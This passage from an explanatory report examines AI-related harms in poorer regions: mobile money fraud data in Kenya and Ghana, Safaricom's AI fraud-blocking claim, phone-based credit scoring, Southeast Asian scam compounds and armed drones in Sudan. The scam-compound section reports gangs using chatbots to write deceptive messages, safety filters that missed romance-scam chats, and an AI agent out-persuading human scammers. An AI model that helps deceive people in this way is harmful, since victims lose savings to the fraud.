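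The size of the sample matters more than the percentages. At the committee's rate, Kenya would record about 200 cases a year, while Ghana, which has fewer people, records almost 25,000. Fraud cannot plausibly be 120 times as common in Ghana. Ghana's central bank gets reports from the companies that handle complaints, while the Kenyan committee counts only the cases that reach the authorities.

The Central Bank of Kenya's figures cover yet another group. Banks reported 353 frauds in 2024, up from 173, and lost Sh1.59 billion, up from Sh412.5 million. The average loss was about Sh4.5 million, so most of these frauds probably had little to do with market traders. About half of the losses came through mobile banking, which is separate from mobile money and lets customers use their bank accounts by phone.

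Njaaga reports mobile money fraud losses of Sh1.09 billion over 11 months of 2026 in *Banks lose Sh1.9bn to fraud as mobile money scams rise*. That is about Sh3 for every Sh100,000 of M-PESA's yearly turnover of nearly Sh42 trillion. The rate is low because people make billions of honest payments and because many victims never report the fraud.

Household surveys can find fraud victims who never reported it. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that specialises in field studies, has surveyed users of digital finance in Kenya, and CGAP, a research group on financial services for poor people, has surveyed them in Ghana. Interviewers ask a sample of users whether anyone has tried to defraud them, whether they lost money and whether they complained. Both organisations found that scam calls and messages were common. They carried out their main surveys on the subject before ChatGPT's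 release, so the results show that the problem had become large without AI, but not how much AI has added to it.

Companies that sell fraud protection publish the fraud figures that journalists quote most. Sumsub and Smile ID sell identity checks, and their reports draw largely on the checks they run for clients. A bank that hires them probably already has a fraud problem, a rejected check indicates only suspected fraud, and the companies earn more if readers are worried. Their figures aren't necessarily false, but they aren't comparable to a central bank's count of losses.

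Fraud figures from the same company can give opposite impressions. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company that also sells fraud prevention, found that 77% of Kenyans had been targets of fraud by email, online, phone call or text (Kajilwa, *Alarm as 77pc Kenyans report being targeted by tech fraudsters*). Yet TransUnion's *H1 2026 Update* (2026) reports that suspected digital fraud in Africa fell in 2025 to 2.6% of the activity the company monitors. The 77% counts people who noticed an attempt, and neither figure counts people who lost money.

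### Losses in days of income

The harm formula can be used to compare Kenya with Ireland, whose central bank publishes a full annual total for payment fraud. Fraudulent payments in Ireland came to €179 million in 2025, about one payment in every 10,000 (Central Bank of Ireland, *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025*, 2026). The nearest equivalent for Kenya is the sum of the Sh1.9 billion that banks lost in 2025 and about Sh1.2 billion in mobile money losses, which is a full year at Njaaga's rate.

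| Recorded payment fraud in a year | Kenya | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Total | about Sh3.1bn | €179m |
| Per person | Sh56 | €33 |
| Average income per person per day (rough) | Sh850 | €165 |
| **Days of income lost per person** | **0.07** | **0.20** |

Ireland's recorded losses are about three times Kenya's, even when measured in days of income. This counts against the idea that fraud must hurt poorer countries more, and it differs from the invented example of countries A and B. One explanation is that Irish people make far more of their payments electronically and have more money in their accounts to steal. Another is that Kenya's records omit a larger share of losses. If Irish records were complete and Kenyan records included less than a third of losses, Kenya's actual losses in days of income would be higher than Ireland's.

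Recovery of stolen money could also reverse the comparison with Ireland. Safaricom recovered 46% of reported fraud losses in the year to March 2026. At that recovery rate for all Kenyan fraud, Kenya would be worse off than Ireland if Irish victims bore less than about 18% of their losses. Irish banks must refund most card fraud, because European Union law limits what a customer pays to €50 when a thief uses her card without permission, unless she was dishonest or grossly careless. The limit does not apply when a caller persuades a customer to send the money herself, and she may then bear the whole loss.

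A Kenyan who loses Sh10,000 to mobile money fraud loses about 12 days of average income. If she reports it and recovers the average share, 46%, she still loses about six days of income. If she never reports it, she loses all 12. An Irish cardholder who has 12 days of income stolen, about €1,950, pays at most €50, or a third of one day's income. The six-day figure may understate the typical Kenyan loss, because 46% is the share of money recovered, not of victims repaid, and a company may find it easier to recover a few large sums than many small ones. Kenya publishes no national figures for the money that victims get back.

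### Safaricom's claim to stop 94% of fraud

AI also helps prevent fraud. On 14 October 2026, Safaricom's chief executive, Peter Ndegwa, told the company's cybersecurity summit in Nairobi that it uses AI to prevent 94% of attempted fraud in real time (Whitehead, 2026, *Safaricom Says AI Blocks 94% of Fraud*). The software learns how each customer normally behaves and looks for payments that don't fit. Safaricom is well placed to do this because it runs both the phone network and the dominant payment system.

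The figure is a chief executive's statement about his own company, and it doesn't explain how Safaricom counts attempts. A company can count only the frauds it catches or hears about. If it stops 94 of the 100 attempts it knows of, but another 50 succeed and the victims tell nobody, the true rate is 94 out of 150, or 63%. The trader who willingly sends money to a stranger is among the most likely to be missed, because the payment comes from her own phone with her own PIN.

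Ndegwa's figure also doesn't measure how often the software blocks honest customers. If one M-PESA payment in 100,000 were fraudulent, there would be about 464,000 attempts a year, and stopping 94% would leave 28,000 successful frauds. If the software also wrongly blocked one honest payment in 10,000, it would stop 4.6 million of them a year, more than ten for every fraud it caught. Fraud reports would not record the harm to a trader who could not pay her supplier because of such an error.

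He also did not compare AI with what Safaricom did before. If older rules, such as a limit on payments from a new SIM card, would have stopped 85% of attempts, then AI reduced successful frauds from 15 to six in every 100 attempts. That would be a real achievement, but a smaller one than the headline suggests. If attempts doubled, Safaricom would have to stop 97% of them to keep losses level.

Safaricom also reported an 82% reduction in fraud incidents for the year to March 2026, short of its 90% target, according to Wakoba. The number of remaining frauds cannot be calculated from that percentage alone.

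Some of the threat comes from Safaricom's own employees and agents. The company dismissed 118 employees in fraud cases that year and referred 14 cases to the police. It also recovered Sh953 million in inflated commissions to agents, not much less than the customer losses that Njaaga reports. It trained 972 of its hundreds of thousands of agents in identity checks and ethics. Safaricom now reveals less of a customer's personal information when one person pays another. This simple change may help more than its size suggests, because it gives fraudsters fewer names and numbers to use.

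### Loans scored from phone data

The records that help Safaricom spot fraud can also help a lender decide who gets credit. A scoring model uses data such as how often a person receives money, how much airtime she buys and whether she repaid earlier loans to estimate the chance that she will default. The lender then sets a limit or refuses her. Storchi found that 79% of the mobile money providers that offer credit make loans of up to $20. The lending company JUMO supplies AI-driven scoring to Orange Money, beginning in Burkina Faso.

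AI's contribution is easier to identify in lending than in fraud, because the model helps decide who gets a loan. But the harm is harder to measure, because a lender sees whether its borrowers repay and never learns whether the people it refused would have. So the lender gets no evidence of the mistake when its model wrongly rejects a group of good customers.

Women are one group at risk. Storchi reports a wide gender gap in account ownership in seven of ten countries surveyed, and in most of them women who have accounts are less likely than men to have used them in the past month. A credit-scoring model that rewards frequent use would tend to score those women lower, even if they repay just as well. This is an inference from how such models work, and neither it nor Orembo's example of informal workers shut out of loans is a measurement of refusals. However, a bank that requires a payslip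 or land as security would also refuse most of these borrowers.

### How much of the fraud involves AI

Nobody has shown what share of mobile money fraud in Kenya or Ghana involves AI. The evidence consists of warnings, examples of fake videos and general statements, such as those allAfrica published from unnamed experts who think generative AI is making scams easier to run at scale. This is enough to establish that some fraudsters use AI.

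Ghana's fraud count gives a rough upper limit on AI's share of cases. If AI had played no part in 2024 and had caused every additional case in 2025, it would account for 8,045 of 24,778 cases, about a third. The true share is probably much lower. *Ghana's financial sector fraud cases rise 48% in 2025* (Nettey, 2026) traces the increase to electronic fraud at payment providers, and the value of mobile money payments in West Africa grew by 34% that year, so fraudsters had more to steal. Providers may also have become better at reporting. The limit could be too low only if AI already contributed to fraud in 2024, or if fraud would have fallen without it.

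Yet the conditions for AI to do more harm already exist. The lower of the two estimates of AI use in Kenya is below one adult in ten, but M-PESA has more than 40 million active customers whom a caller can reach by phone. The payment system exposes them to fraud whether or not they use AI. Refunds, courts and complaint records have not kept pace with that system's growth. If AI made it cheaper to deceive people, many could therefore become victims, with few ways to repair the damage.

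Kenya's cybercrime committee has asked for fraud data to be classified more consistently, and that change would be a good opportunity to start recording suspected fake voices and videos. Victims often cannot tell whether a voice was real, so investigators would need the recordings as well as the complaints. They could start with the fake Fuliza videos, because experts can examine the copies left online. Most of the fraudsters Kenyan police have arrested were in Kenya, so better records could lead to prosecutions, which are much harder when the caller works from an organised scam centre abroad.

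## Scam compounds in Southeast Asia

A scam compound is a guarded site where a gang houses hundreds or thousands of people and makes them defraud strangers online. The best-known compounds are in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, but the people who lose money live in China, South Korea, the United States and many other countries. People are also harmed inside the compounds, where many of those who write the messages are captives. INTERPOL's *Crime Trend Update* (2025) distinguishes two types of victims, the defrauded and the trafficked.

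### From the job advert to the laundered money

*A Wicked Problem* (2026), by the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR), is the fullest recent account of life inside the compounds. Its staff interviewed 19 survivors from ten countries, reviewed statements from 15 more and published testimony from another 30, and spoke to 14 experts. Because it draws on so few interviews, the report is good evidence of how compounds work but poor evidence of how common each practice is.

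Recruiters advertise jobs in customer service, restaurants or computing, often on Facebook, and some hold video interviews and typing tests. Fourteen of the 19 survivors heard about the job from someone they trusted. Managers typically confiscate passports when workers arrive. One Bangladeshi man had to sign an 18-month contract that required him to earn the gang $200,000, or about $365 a day. Survivors described shifts of 16 to 19 hours, sometimes overnight to reach people in other time zones. Managers beat workers who missed their targets, locked them in dark rooms or sold them to other compounds.

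In the most profitable frauds, a worker follows a script to pose as a possible romantic partner or a successful investor. After days or weeks of friendly messages, the worker steers the target to a fake trading site that displays invented profits, and the target keeps sending money until she tries to withdraw it. The money passes through mule accounts, like those the Kenyan gangs use, and then into cryptocurrency. Brokers exchange the cryptocurrency for ordinary money and move it back into banks. Gangs also force some captives to open mule accounts in their own names, and police in their home countries may later charge them with the fraud.

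### Why gangs chose the borderlands

Scam gangs need places where the police will leave them alone and thousands of people can be online all day. They found such places in Myanmar's lawless border areas and in special economic zones in Cambodia and Laos, according to The News International's *Asian scam centre crime gangs expanding worldwide*. Governments relax their normal rules in these zones to attract investors. On Myanmar's border with Thailand, an armed group called the Karen National Army protected compounds. The United States imposed sanctions on the group in May 2025.

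State control is often corrupt as well as weak. Survivors told OHCHR that immigration officials had picked them out of queues for the traffickers, and that compound managers knew about raids in advance.

A lack of infrastructure can protect people from some AI harms, but it gave no protection here, because a gang that earns millions can buy its own internet connection even where the nearest village has none. Compounds near the Thai border relied on Thailand for electricity, internet access and fuel. When Thai authorities disrupted these supplies in 2025, gangs allegedly turned to Starlink satellite receivers. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) reports that smugglers also move satellite equipment for scam operations by sea between Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines.

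### How much money and how many people

Five figures appear in almost every article about the compounds, and they count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| $18–37 billion in 2023 | Losses of people in East and Southeast Asia | UNODC |
| $88.3–114.1 billion in 2025 | The same, plus Australia and New Zealand | UNODC |
| $43.8 billion a year | What gangs in the Mekong region take, from victims anywhere | United States Institute of Peace |
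| $64 billion a year | What scam operations take worldwide | United States Institute of Peace |
| 300,000 people | Workers, willing or not | Several bodies, including the Institute of Peace |

The 2023 range of losses comes from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2024). UNODC's *Southeast Asia* (2025), a summary of its April 2025 report *Inflection Point*, puts the gangs' annual profits at just under $40 billion. UNODC released its newest estimate in July 2026 and said losses had at least tripled in two years, according to The Straits Times' *Scam losses soar in Asia* (2026). That is true if we compare the low ends of the two ranges, or the high ends, but the lowest figure for 2025 is only 2.4 times the highest for 2023. The newest estimate adds Australia and New Zealand, which probably explains little of the rise, since their 33 million people would account for less than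 $7 billion even if they lost $200 each.

UNODC counts losses by where victims live, so its totals leave out losses in the United States and Europe. Most fraud victims never go to the police, so any regional total also has to include a guess at unreported losses. Koroleva gives UNODC's range without the calculation behind it, but the range is $26 billion wide, which suggests that the guess is a large part of the total.

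The Institute of Peace's revenue estimate of $43.8 billion is exactly what 300,000 workers would bring in at $400 a day, every day of the year. This suggests the revenue estimate was calculated from the workforce estimate, in which case neither can be used to confirm the other. The daily rate is plausible, since the Bangladeshi man's contract required about $365 a day.

Some of these figures have changed meaning as people repeated them. OHCHR describes the $64 billion as profits, but UNICRI (2026), the United Nations' crime research institute, cites OHCHR and calls it revenues. OHCHR reports "at least" 300,000 workers, while The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026) reports "up to" 300,000. INTERPOL found that 74% of the victims in its police notices had been trafficked to Southeast Asia. OHCHR, citing INTERPOL, says instead that 74% of all compounds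 are in the Mekong region, and UNICRI repeats this as roughly three-quarters.

Nobody knows how many of the 300,000 are captives. OHCHR believes gangs deceived the majority, and it was told that even people who came knowingly were often unable to leave. Official records help little in estimating the number. Laos removed 6,364 people from one economic zone between September 2022 and December 2024, and formally recognised 25 of them as trafficking victims.

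### What AI does inside

The clearest use of AI in the compounds is translation. The gangs first targeted Chinese speakers and later people all over the world, so a worker from Myanmar may have to win the trust of a victim in Japan. *Asian Online Scam Victims Lost Upto $114 Billion In 2025* (2026) lists AI translation among the tools that UNODC found criminal networks using. Translation probably matters more here than in Kenyan or Ghanaian fraud, where the caller already speaks the victim's language.

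OHCHR also reports that gangs use AI to write scripts, pick targets, imitate faces and help launder money. Citing UNODC's *Emerging threats* (2025), it adds that criminals use AI to find future captives by searching social media for people in money trouble, whom recruiters can then approach with a fake job.

The evidence on imitating faces is more mixed. In 2024 UNODC observed that gangs still preferred to hire human models for video calls because live face-swapping software was not good enough. Its monitoring of online criminal markets that year found that mentions of deepfakes had risen by more than 600% within months, but mentions reflect advertising and talk, and are weak evidence of use. By July 2026 UNODC had documented criminals using deepfakes and automated fraud, according to Koroleva. UNODC has not estimated how much of the stolen money was taken with the help of AI.

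AI companies can see some of the scam compounds' use of AI in their own records. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts used to translate and write messages for a romance scam, and Meta linked the activity to a new compound in Cambodia. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, published in June 2025, OpenAI described another operation, probably also Cambodian, that used its models to write fake job offers in languages including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. These cases confirm that gangs use chatbots to translate and draft messages, and that their targets include people in poor countries.

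Bans are much weaker evidence of scale. WhatsApp said it had banned 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025, but it did not say how many used AI. Gangs can also run open-weight models that no company monitors, and romance scams are hard to spot even on monitored models because most of the conversation looks like two people getting to know each other. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gilad Gressel and colleagues, December 2025) tested popular safety filters on romance-scam conversations and found that they flagged none.

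AI also helps potential victims. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to check whether something is a scam up to three times as often as scammers use it to run one.

### Savers and captives

People in East Asia appear to lose more to these scams than people in the West. UNODC found that China, South Korea and Taiwan reported the region's largest losses. Americans lost about $10 billion in 2024 to scams based in Southeast Asia, according to UN News (2026), or $29 per person, which is about an eighth of a day's average income. UNODC's lower figure for Asia and the Pacific comes to about $38 per person, or roughly one day's income in a region that is much poorer on average.

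The two totals are not strictly comparable, because only UNODC's includes scams run from anywhere. Even if just a quarter of UNODC's lower figure came from the compounds, people in the region would still lose twice as many days of income as Americans. OHCHR cites a survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry-backed group, in which only 22% of victims in the region had recovered any of their money.

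The captives' losses are harder to measure in money. If gangs hold half of the 300,000 workers against their will, those captives lose about 150,000 years of liberty every year, and some are injured or killed. Families also lose money. One survivor's family mortgaged its farm and pond to pay a recruiter $3,000, more than a year's average income in Bangladesh or Myanmar, and gangs have demanded ransoms of up to $100,000. An estimate based on dollars stolen would miss nearly all of this harm and place most of the total in the savers' countries, although the worst injuries happen inside the compounds.

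The authorities fail to stop the trafficking, and after their release many captives face detention, fines for overstaying a visa, or criminal charges. Chinese savers who are scammed can at least report the theft without fear of arrest.

### The crackdowns of 2025 and 2026

Governments acted against the compounds more forcefully in 2025 than ever before. In February, about 7,000 people left compounds on the Thailand-Myanmar border in just over two weeks. In October, a raid on KK Park, one of the largest sites there, freed more than 1,000 people in a day. These roughly 8,000 people would make up less than 3% of the estimated workforce. Observers told OHCHR that compounds often reopened or moved after raids and quickly found new workers.

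Other governments targeted the compounds' owners. In September a Chinese court sentenced 11 people to death over compounds in Kokang, in northern Myanmar. In October the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on 146 people and companies linked to Cambodia's Prince Group, and American prosecutors moved to seize bitcoin worth $14 billion. The bitcoin was worth about a third of what the Mekong gangs are thought to take in a year, so this was probably the most damaging single action against the industry. Cambodia later arrested and deported the group's chairman, Chen Zhi, and by July 2026 it had extradited several alleged bosses to China.

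The gangs have spread beyond Southeast Asia. According to Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*, UNODC's regional chief said in 2025 that this was partly natural growth and partly a hedge against disruption. Some operations can move within 24 hours. OHCHR lists scam centres in Pacific island states, South Asia, the Gulf, West Africa and the Americas, and INTERPOL thinks West Africa could become a new hub. UNICRI cites an INTERPOL operation against online scams in Africa that led to 651 arrests, announced in February 2026, and another in the Middle East and North Africa that led to 201, announced in May.

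*A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) describes scam centres in four regions of the world, in prisons, apartments and villas as well as compounds. A centre in West Africa may have moved there from Cambodia, or local criminals may have copied the business without any help from Southeast Asia. Nobody has counted how many centres moved and how many are new.

### Whether AI will replace the workers

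Gangs may no longer need captives if software can hold the conversations. Gressel and colleagues provide the best evidence that it can. They interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations and concluded that 87% of the labour was structured chat that a language model could take over. In a small week-long experiment, an AI agent persuaded 46% of participants to do what it asked, compared with 18% for human operators.

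Yet recruitment has not slowed. In July 2026 the International Organization for Migration reported a sharp rise in trafficking into the centres. Its head, Amy Pope, said recruiters were seeking people who often spoke English very well and had degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns of Growing Trafficking Pipeline to Online Scam Centers* (2026). Koroleva reports that adverts linked to the industry also asked for German, Polish, Dutch and Norwegian, among other languages. Gangs would be unlikely to seek these skills if AI translation had made them useless. The rise in detected cases could partly reflect better detection, but the adverts are direct evidence of what gangs want.

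Replacing captive workers with AI saves a gang little because the workers cost it little. A recruiter charges between $500 and $7,000 per worker, according to Global Issues' *Digital tools fuel a new era of human trafficking, UN report reveals* (2026). A worker who brings in $400 a day covers even the highest fee in 18 days, and many captives receive only part of their promised wages. If AI doubles what each worker can steal, buying another captive becomes more profitable, as long as the gang can find enough targets and enough mule accounts to receive the money.

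Demand for trafficked workers could still fall if AI began running entire scams without supervision, or if raids made large workforces too risky. Holding thousands of captives requires walls, guards and bribed officials, and captives can testify after a rescue, whereas a few people with computers in a rented villa are much harder to find. This would spare people whom gangs would otherwise have trafficked, but savers would be no safer from scams, and police would lose the witnesses who now lead them to the compounds.

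A fall in recruitment fees would be one sign of such a change, because gangs that needed fewer workers would pay less to recruit each one. UNODC has published a range for these fees but not how they have changed over time.

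## Armed drones in Sudan

Both sides in Sudan's civil war, like the scam gangs on Myanmar's border, have imported technology that the country around them lacks. Their armed drones can reach any part of a country three times the size of France. Drones killed almost three-quarters of the civilians whose deaths the United Nations verified in the first ten months of 2026. As far as anyone has shown, people steer these drones or give them coordinates to fly to. Sudan is therefore a proxy case that provides a lot of evidence about how advanced weapons reach a poor country, but much less about AI.

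The war began on 15 April 2023, when a power struggle between the Sudanese Armed Forces (the army) and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, became open fighting in the capital, Khartoum. The army retook Khartoum in March 2025. The RSF dominates the west, where it captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025. Much of the fighting has since moved to Kordofan, between the west and Khartoum, and to Blue Nile in the south-east. ACLED, which records armed conflicts, counted at least 59,000 deaths in three years, almost certainly an undercount according to its *How do escalating tensions in the Middle East affect the Sudan conflict?* (2026). Other estimates run from 150,000 to 400,000, according to Think Global Health. About 34 million people, almost two in three, need aid, according to Magdy's *Drone strikes killed over 1,000 civilians in Sudan in 5 months* (2026).

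### From dropped mortar rounds to long-range strikes

The first armed drones in the war were small. In 2024 Human Rights Watch analysed 49 photographs and videos of weapons in the war, most of them apparently filmed by fighters. It found that both sides were flying civilian quadcopters sold by the Chinese company DJI, some of them modified to drop mortar rounds. The earliest video of a drop was from July 2023. Witnesses to the fighting in the Darfur city of El Geneina in spring 2023 described no drones, but by November the RSF was flying them over a suburb of the city.

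The army soon had larger aircraft. It used an Iranian Mohajer-6 to hit a building about 45 kilometres north of Khartoum sometime between July and November 2023. The Mohajer-6 can carry two guided missiles and fly for about 12 hours, up to 200 kilometres from its controllers, according to *The Myth of the Gamechanger* (Kurtz, Lacher and Tull, 2025). It usually flies too high for shoulder-fired missiles to reach.

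For more than a year, the army carried out most of the drone strikes. By August 2024 ACLED had recorded over 280 army drone strikes, 98% of them in Khartoum state, and at least ten by the RSF. But the RSF's range was already growing. In April 2024 it reportedly launched its first one-way attack drones, which explode on impact, at the eastern city of Gedaref. Space War reported that in May 2025 drones struck Port Sudan, the army's base on the Red Sea, some 1,500 kilometres from the RSF's bases in Darfur.

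Satellite images show that the RSF's drone fleet grew quickly. The Independent reported 13 delta-wing drones near the RSF-held airport at Nyala, in South Darfur, that May. Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab had counted 43 attack drones and 36 launchers there by 29 September, according to Sudan Tribune (2025). All 43 had appeared within three days. At least 23 of them resembled the Iranian Shahed-136, which has a range of 1,500 to 2,500 kilometres.

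The army also kept adding drones. Wreckage from strikes in Darfur and Kordofan contained parts consistent with the Turkish Akinci, a larger aircraft than the Mohajer-6. Sudan's arms industry built the Safrouq, which can fly 600 kilometres with up to 40 kilograms of explosive, according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudan's army, RSF escalate conflict with advanced drone warfare* (2025). ADF Magazine's *Drones Take on Growing Role in Sudan's Conflict as Technology Advances* (2025) reported that the army wanted the Safrouq partly because the RSF was using a Belarusian system, the Groza-S, to jam or mislead incoming drones.

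Drones have not decided the war in Sudan. Kurtz and his co-authors argue that large drones give a clear advantage only against an enemy that has no drones or defences of its own, fights in the open and has nowhere to hide. Both sides in Sudan have drones and defences, and in April 2026 ACLED thought neither was close to winning.

### The suppliers and their denials

ACLED names Egypt, Russia, Iran and Turkey as suppliers of drone technology to the army. It names the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as the RSF's supplier, through transit points in countries such as Chad, Libya and Ethiopia. Think Global Health lists the same suppliers, but both cite Al Jazeera, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

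Physical evidence is stronger, but it rarely identifies the final supplier. Human Rights Watch examined images of crates of the Serbian munitions that RSF drones had been dropping. The markings showed that the maker had shipped the crates to the UAE's armed forces, but not who sent them on to Sudan. An anonymous source said the contract prohibited re-export.

In September 2026, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council published the most detailed account of foreign support for the RSF. According to Le Poidevin's *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes* (2026), the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that people and companies in the UAE, Chad, Libya and Somalia had supplied the RSF with weapons, training and foreign personnel. Up to 2,000 Colombian contractors had worked with RSF units, and Global Issues' *Outside forces fuel Sudan war, new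 report finds* (2026) says they were directly involved in operating combat drones. Witnesses told the mission that some of them had first trained alongside RSF fighters for two months at a site in the UAE. Human Rights Watch's *Sudan*, based on its own 2026 investigation, names an Abu Dhabi security company that hired hundreds of them.

The mission's inquiry into the army's suppliers is at an earlier stage, but the mission found that the army had greatly expanded its drone fleet with foreign systems since late 2023 and used some of them on civilian sites, including a market in Blue Nile.

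The UAE says "it is not involved in the civil war in Sudan" and has not armed anyone there since the war began, according to The National's *UN report finds Sudanese Armed Forces used foreign-supplied drones in attacks* (2026). It told the mission that it had investigated the companies concerned and found no link to mercenaries. Chad's ambassador in Geneva called the allegations against Chad false. Somalia said it did not allow its territory to be used for the war, but admitted "gaps" in information-sharing with its regions. DJI told Human Rights Watch that it did not know of either side using its drones and could not track how customers used them.

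The UN arms embargo, in place since 2004, covers only Darfur, so a drone delivered to the army at Port Sudan breaks it only if the drone ends up in Darfur. The mission wants to extend the embargo to all of Sudan, and the UAE says it does too.

### How many people the drones have killed

The best count of civilian deaths comes from a November press release by OHCHR, the UN human rights office, published as allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). The count includes only deaths that the office could confirm.

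| 2026 | Civilians killed, all causes | Killed by drones | Drone deaths per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 1,390 | about 1,110 | 185 |
| July to October | 840 | about 520 | 130 |
| **Ten months** | **2,230** | **1,630** | **163** |

Drone deaths varied much more than the monthly averages suggest. Drones killed at least 306 people in the first three weeks of October, according to OHCHR figures that allAfrica published that month. If the verified total includes nearly all of them, drones killed little more than 200 civilians in the rest of the four months. That lull would fit ACLED's *Where is Sudan's frontline moving next?*, which reported a sharp fall in RSF drone strikes on the besieged city of El Obeid.

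OHCHR interviews victims, survivors and witnesses, but some people stay silent because they fear retaliation, according to its *Human rights situation in Sudan*. ACLED instead compiles reports of violent events and counts everyone killed, including fighters. It recorded 515 drone strikes in 2025, which killed at least 2,670 people. The two counts cover different people in different years, so the drop from 2,670 to 1,630 does not mean that drones are killing fewer people. Both are minimums, and ACLED's also leaves out anyone who died later from hunger or lack of medical care.

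Published growth rates also differ. ACLED reported that strikes rose by 81% in 2025 and deaths by nearly 600%. Think Global Health, which also uses ACLED's data, reported that strikes rose from 277 to 472, or 70%. ACLED revises its records as new reports arrive, so the two figures probably come from versions of the data from different months.

Recorded deaths per drone strike at least doubled between 2024 and 2025 in both versions of ACLED's figures. The percentages in the newer version imply about 285 strikes and 380 deaths in 2024, or 1.3 deaths per strike, compared with 5.2 in 2025. The older version, quoted by Sudan Tribune, puts drone deaths since the war began at 2,200, with 80% of them in 2025. That works out to 3.7 deaths per strike in 2025 and at most 1.6 in 2024. Heavier drones and more attacks on crowds could explain the increase, but so could better reporting of the worst attacks.

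Figures for recent months are less reliable. Small Wars Journal's *Drone War Comes For Civilians in Sudan* (2026) gives 198 strikes and 478 deaths in 2026 up to 12 March, or only 2.4 deaths per strike. By late March, the UN had reported more than 500 civilians killed by drones that year. The extra days explain some of the difference, but the lower figure probably also missed deaths that nobody had yet reported.

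### The comparison with Ukraine

Russia sends far more drones against Ukraine than either side in Sudan could launch. The UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine verified 2,514 civilian deaths in 2025. Short-range drones caused 577 of them, and long-range weapons, which include both missiles and drones, caused another 682. Drones therefore caused between 577 and 1,259 of the verified deaths, or 48 to 105 a month.

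Sudan's verified count for 2026 is 163 civilian deaths a month. Adjusted for Sudan's population, which is about a third larger than Ukraine's, the risk to civilians was between slightly higher and two and a half times as high as in Ukraine. The two countries' figures are from different years, and a worse 2026 in Ukraine would narrow the gap. But investigators can reach victims and hospital records much more easily in Ukraine, so Sudan's count probably misses more deaths.

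The contrast is much greater per drone. Russia launched more than 50,000 long-range drones at Ukraine in 2025, many of them decoys. Even if drones caused every death in the long-range category, they killed roughly one civilian for every 75 launched. ACLED's Sudanese figure of five deaths per strike is not directly comparable, because it includes fighters and counts only reported strikes. But even if only one Sudanese drone in ten was recorded, the unrecorded ones killed nobody, and half of the dead were civilians, Sudan would have lost about one civilian for every four drones launched, nearly 20 times Ukraine's rate.

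Ukraine faces many more attempted drone attacks than Sudan, but each attempt in Sudan is much more likely to succeed and kills more people when it does.

### Why each strike kills so many

Sudan's air defences mostly protect military sites and airports. The RSF has placed advanced systems around Nyala airport, and in September 2025 it claimed to have shot down three Akinci drones in two weeks. The army intercepted drones aimed at Khartoum's airport that October, according to The Soufan Center (2025), though the airport still closed a day after its first landing in two years. Ukraine can warn city residents of approaching drones and has shelters for many residents. A 27-year-old in El Obeid told CNN, "You cannot hide from a drone strike" (Princewill, 2026).

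Markets, where people from many villages gather in the open, were the most frequent drone target in OHCHR's records for the first half of 2026, with at least 39 strikes. Drones also hit civilian vehicles at least 20 times, fuel depots or tankers 17 times, and hospitals and other health facilities 16 times. Some attacks are "double taps", in which a second strike hits the people who have come to help. A double tap on a truck at Dibab, in West Kordofan, killed at least 139 people on 18 October 2026. The next day, a drone attack on Amiet market and a neighbouring area, in the disputed region of Abyei, killed more than 80. UN peacekeepers reached the market first, put out the fires and took more than 27 injured people to their own hospital.

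Strikes on power and fuel sites harm people far from the explosion. Between 20 October and 4 November 2026, 29 strikes that OHCHR attributes to the RSF hit electricity and fuel sites in 11 states. The blackouts interrupted dialysis, surgery and water supplies. Earlier in the year, the same kind of attack had cut services in El Obeid. These losses were dangerous because Sudan's cities depended on this infrastructure and had too little of it to replace what was lost.

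Wounded people often cannot get adequate treatment. During the siege of El Fasher, doctors operated in buried shipping containers, sometimes by the light of a phone, and closed wounds with household sewing kits they had boiled, according to Think Global Health. Surgeons found more than 50 shrapnel injuries in the bowel of a child who had only tiny cuts on his skin. A drone strike on a mosque killed one of the city's senior doctors, Omar Selik, in September 2025.

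The ratio of wounded to dead may reflect this lack of care. In Ukraine, short-range drones injured almost six civilians for each one they killed in 2025. *Foreign support, deadly drone strikes in Sudan war* (Sudan Tribune, 2026) reports that the army killed 70 people and wounded 146, about two for each death, when it struck a teaching hospital in Ed Daein, East Darfur, on 20 March 2026. A large warhead in a crowded building also kills a higher share of its victims than a small drone does, so one attack is not enough to separate the two causes.

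Almost nobody is held accountable for these attacks. On 29 November 2026 two strikes in West Kordofan killed 14 people, eight of them in a civilian vehicle. A local rights group, citing eyewitnesses, blamed the army for the attack on the vehicle, and a military source denied it (Xinhua, *14 civilians killed in 2 drone attacks in W. Sudan*, 2026). There is no court that both sides accept to settle such a dispute. Sudan's government also objects to treating the army and the RSF as equivalent (Dabanga, *UN Human Rights Council urged to widen Sudan arms embargo*). The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned that drone attacks on civilians would get worse if they met with "utter impunity" (UN News, *Armed drones leading cause of civilian death in Sudan war*, 2026).

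Suppliers also risk little. Human Rights Watch found that by 2024 the UN had sanctioned only one person for breaking the Darfur embargo. In April 2026 the Security Council's sanctions committee added a retired Colombian colonel based in Abu Dhabi, and his wife, to its sanctions list for recruiting fighters.

### The claim that Sudan is an AI laboratory

*AI-Powered Early Warning Systems and the Governance of Autonomous Surveillance Technologies*, an essay published by the South African conflict-resolution organisation ACCORD, makes the strongest claim about AI in this war. It calls Sudan a "live laboratory" for autonomous drone warfare and says that swarms of AI-enabled drones have carried out coordinated strikes with minimal human oversight. It also describes an attack on a hospital in Kalogi, South Kordofan, as an example of algorithmic targeting. iAfrica repeated these claims in a summary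 of the essay but added no evidence.

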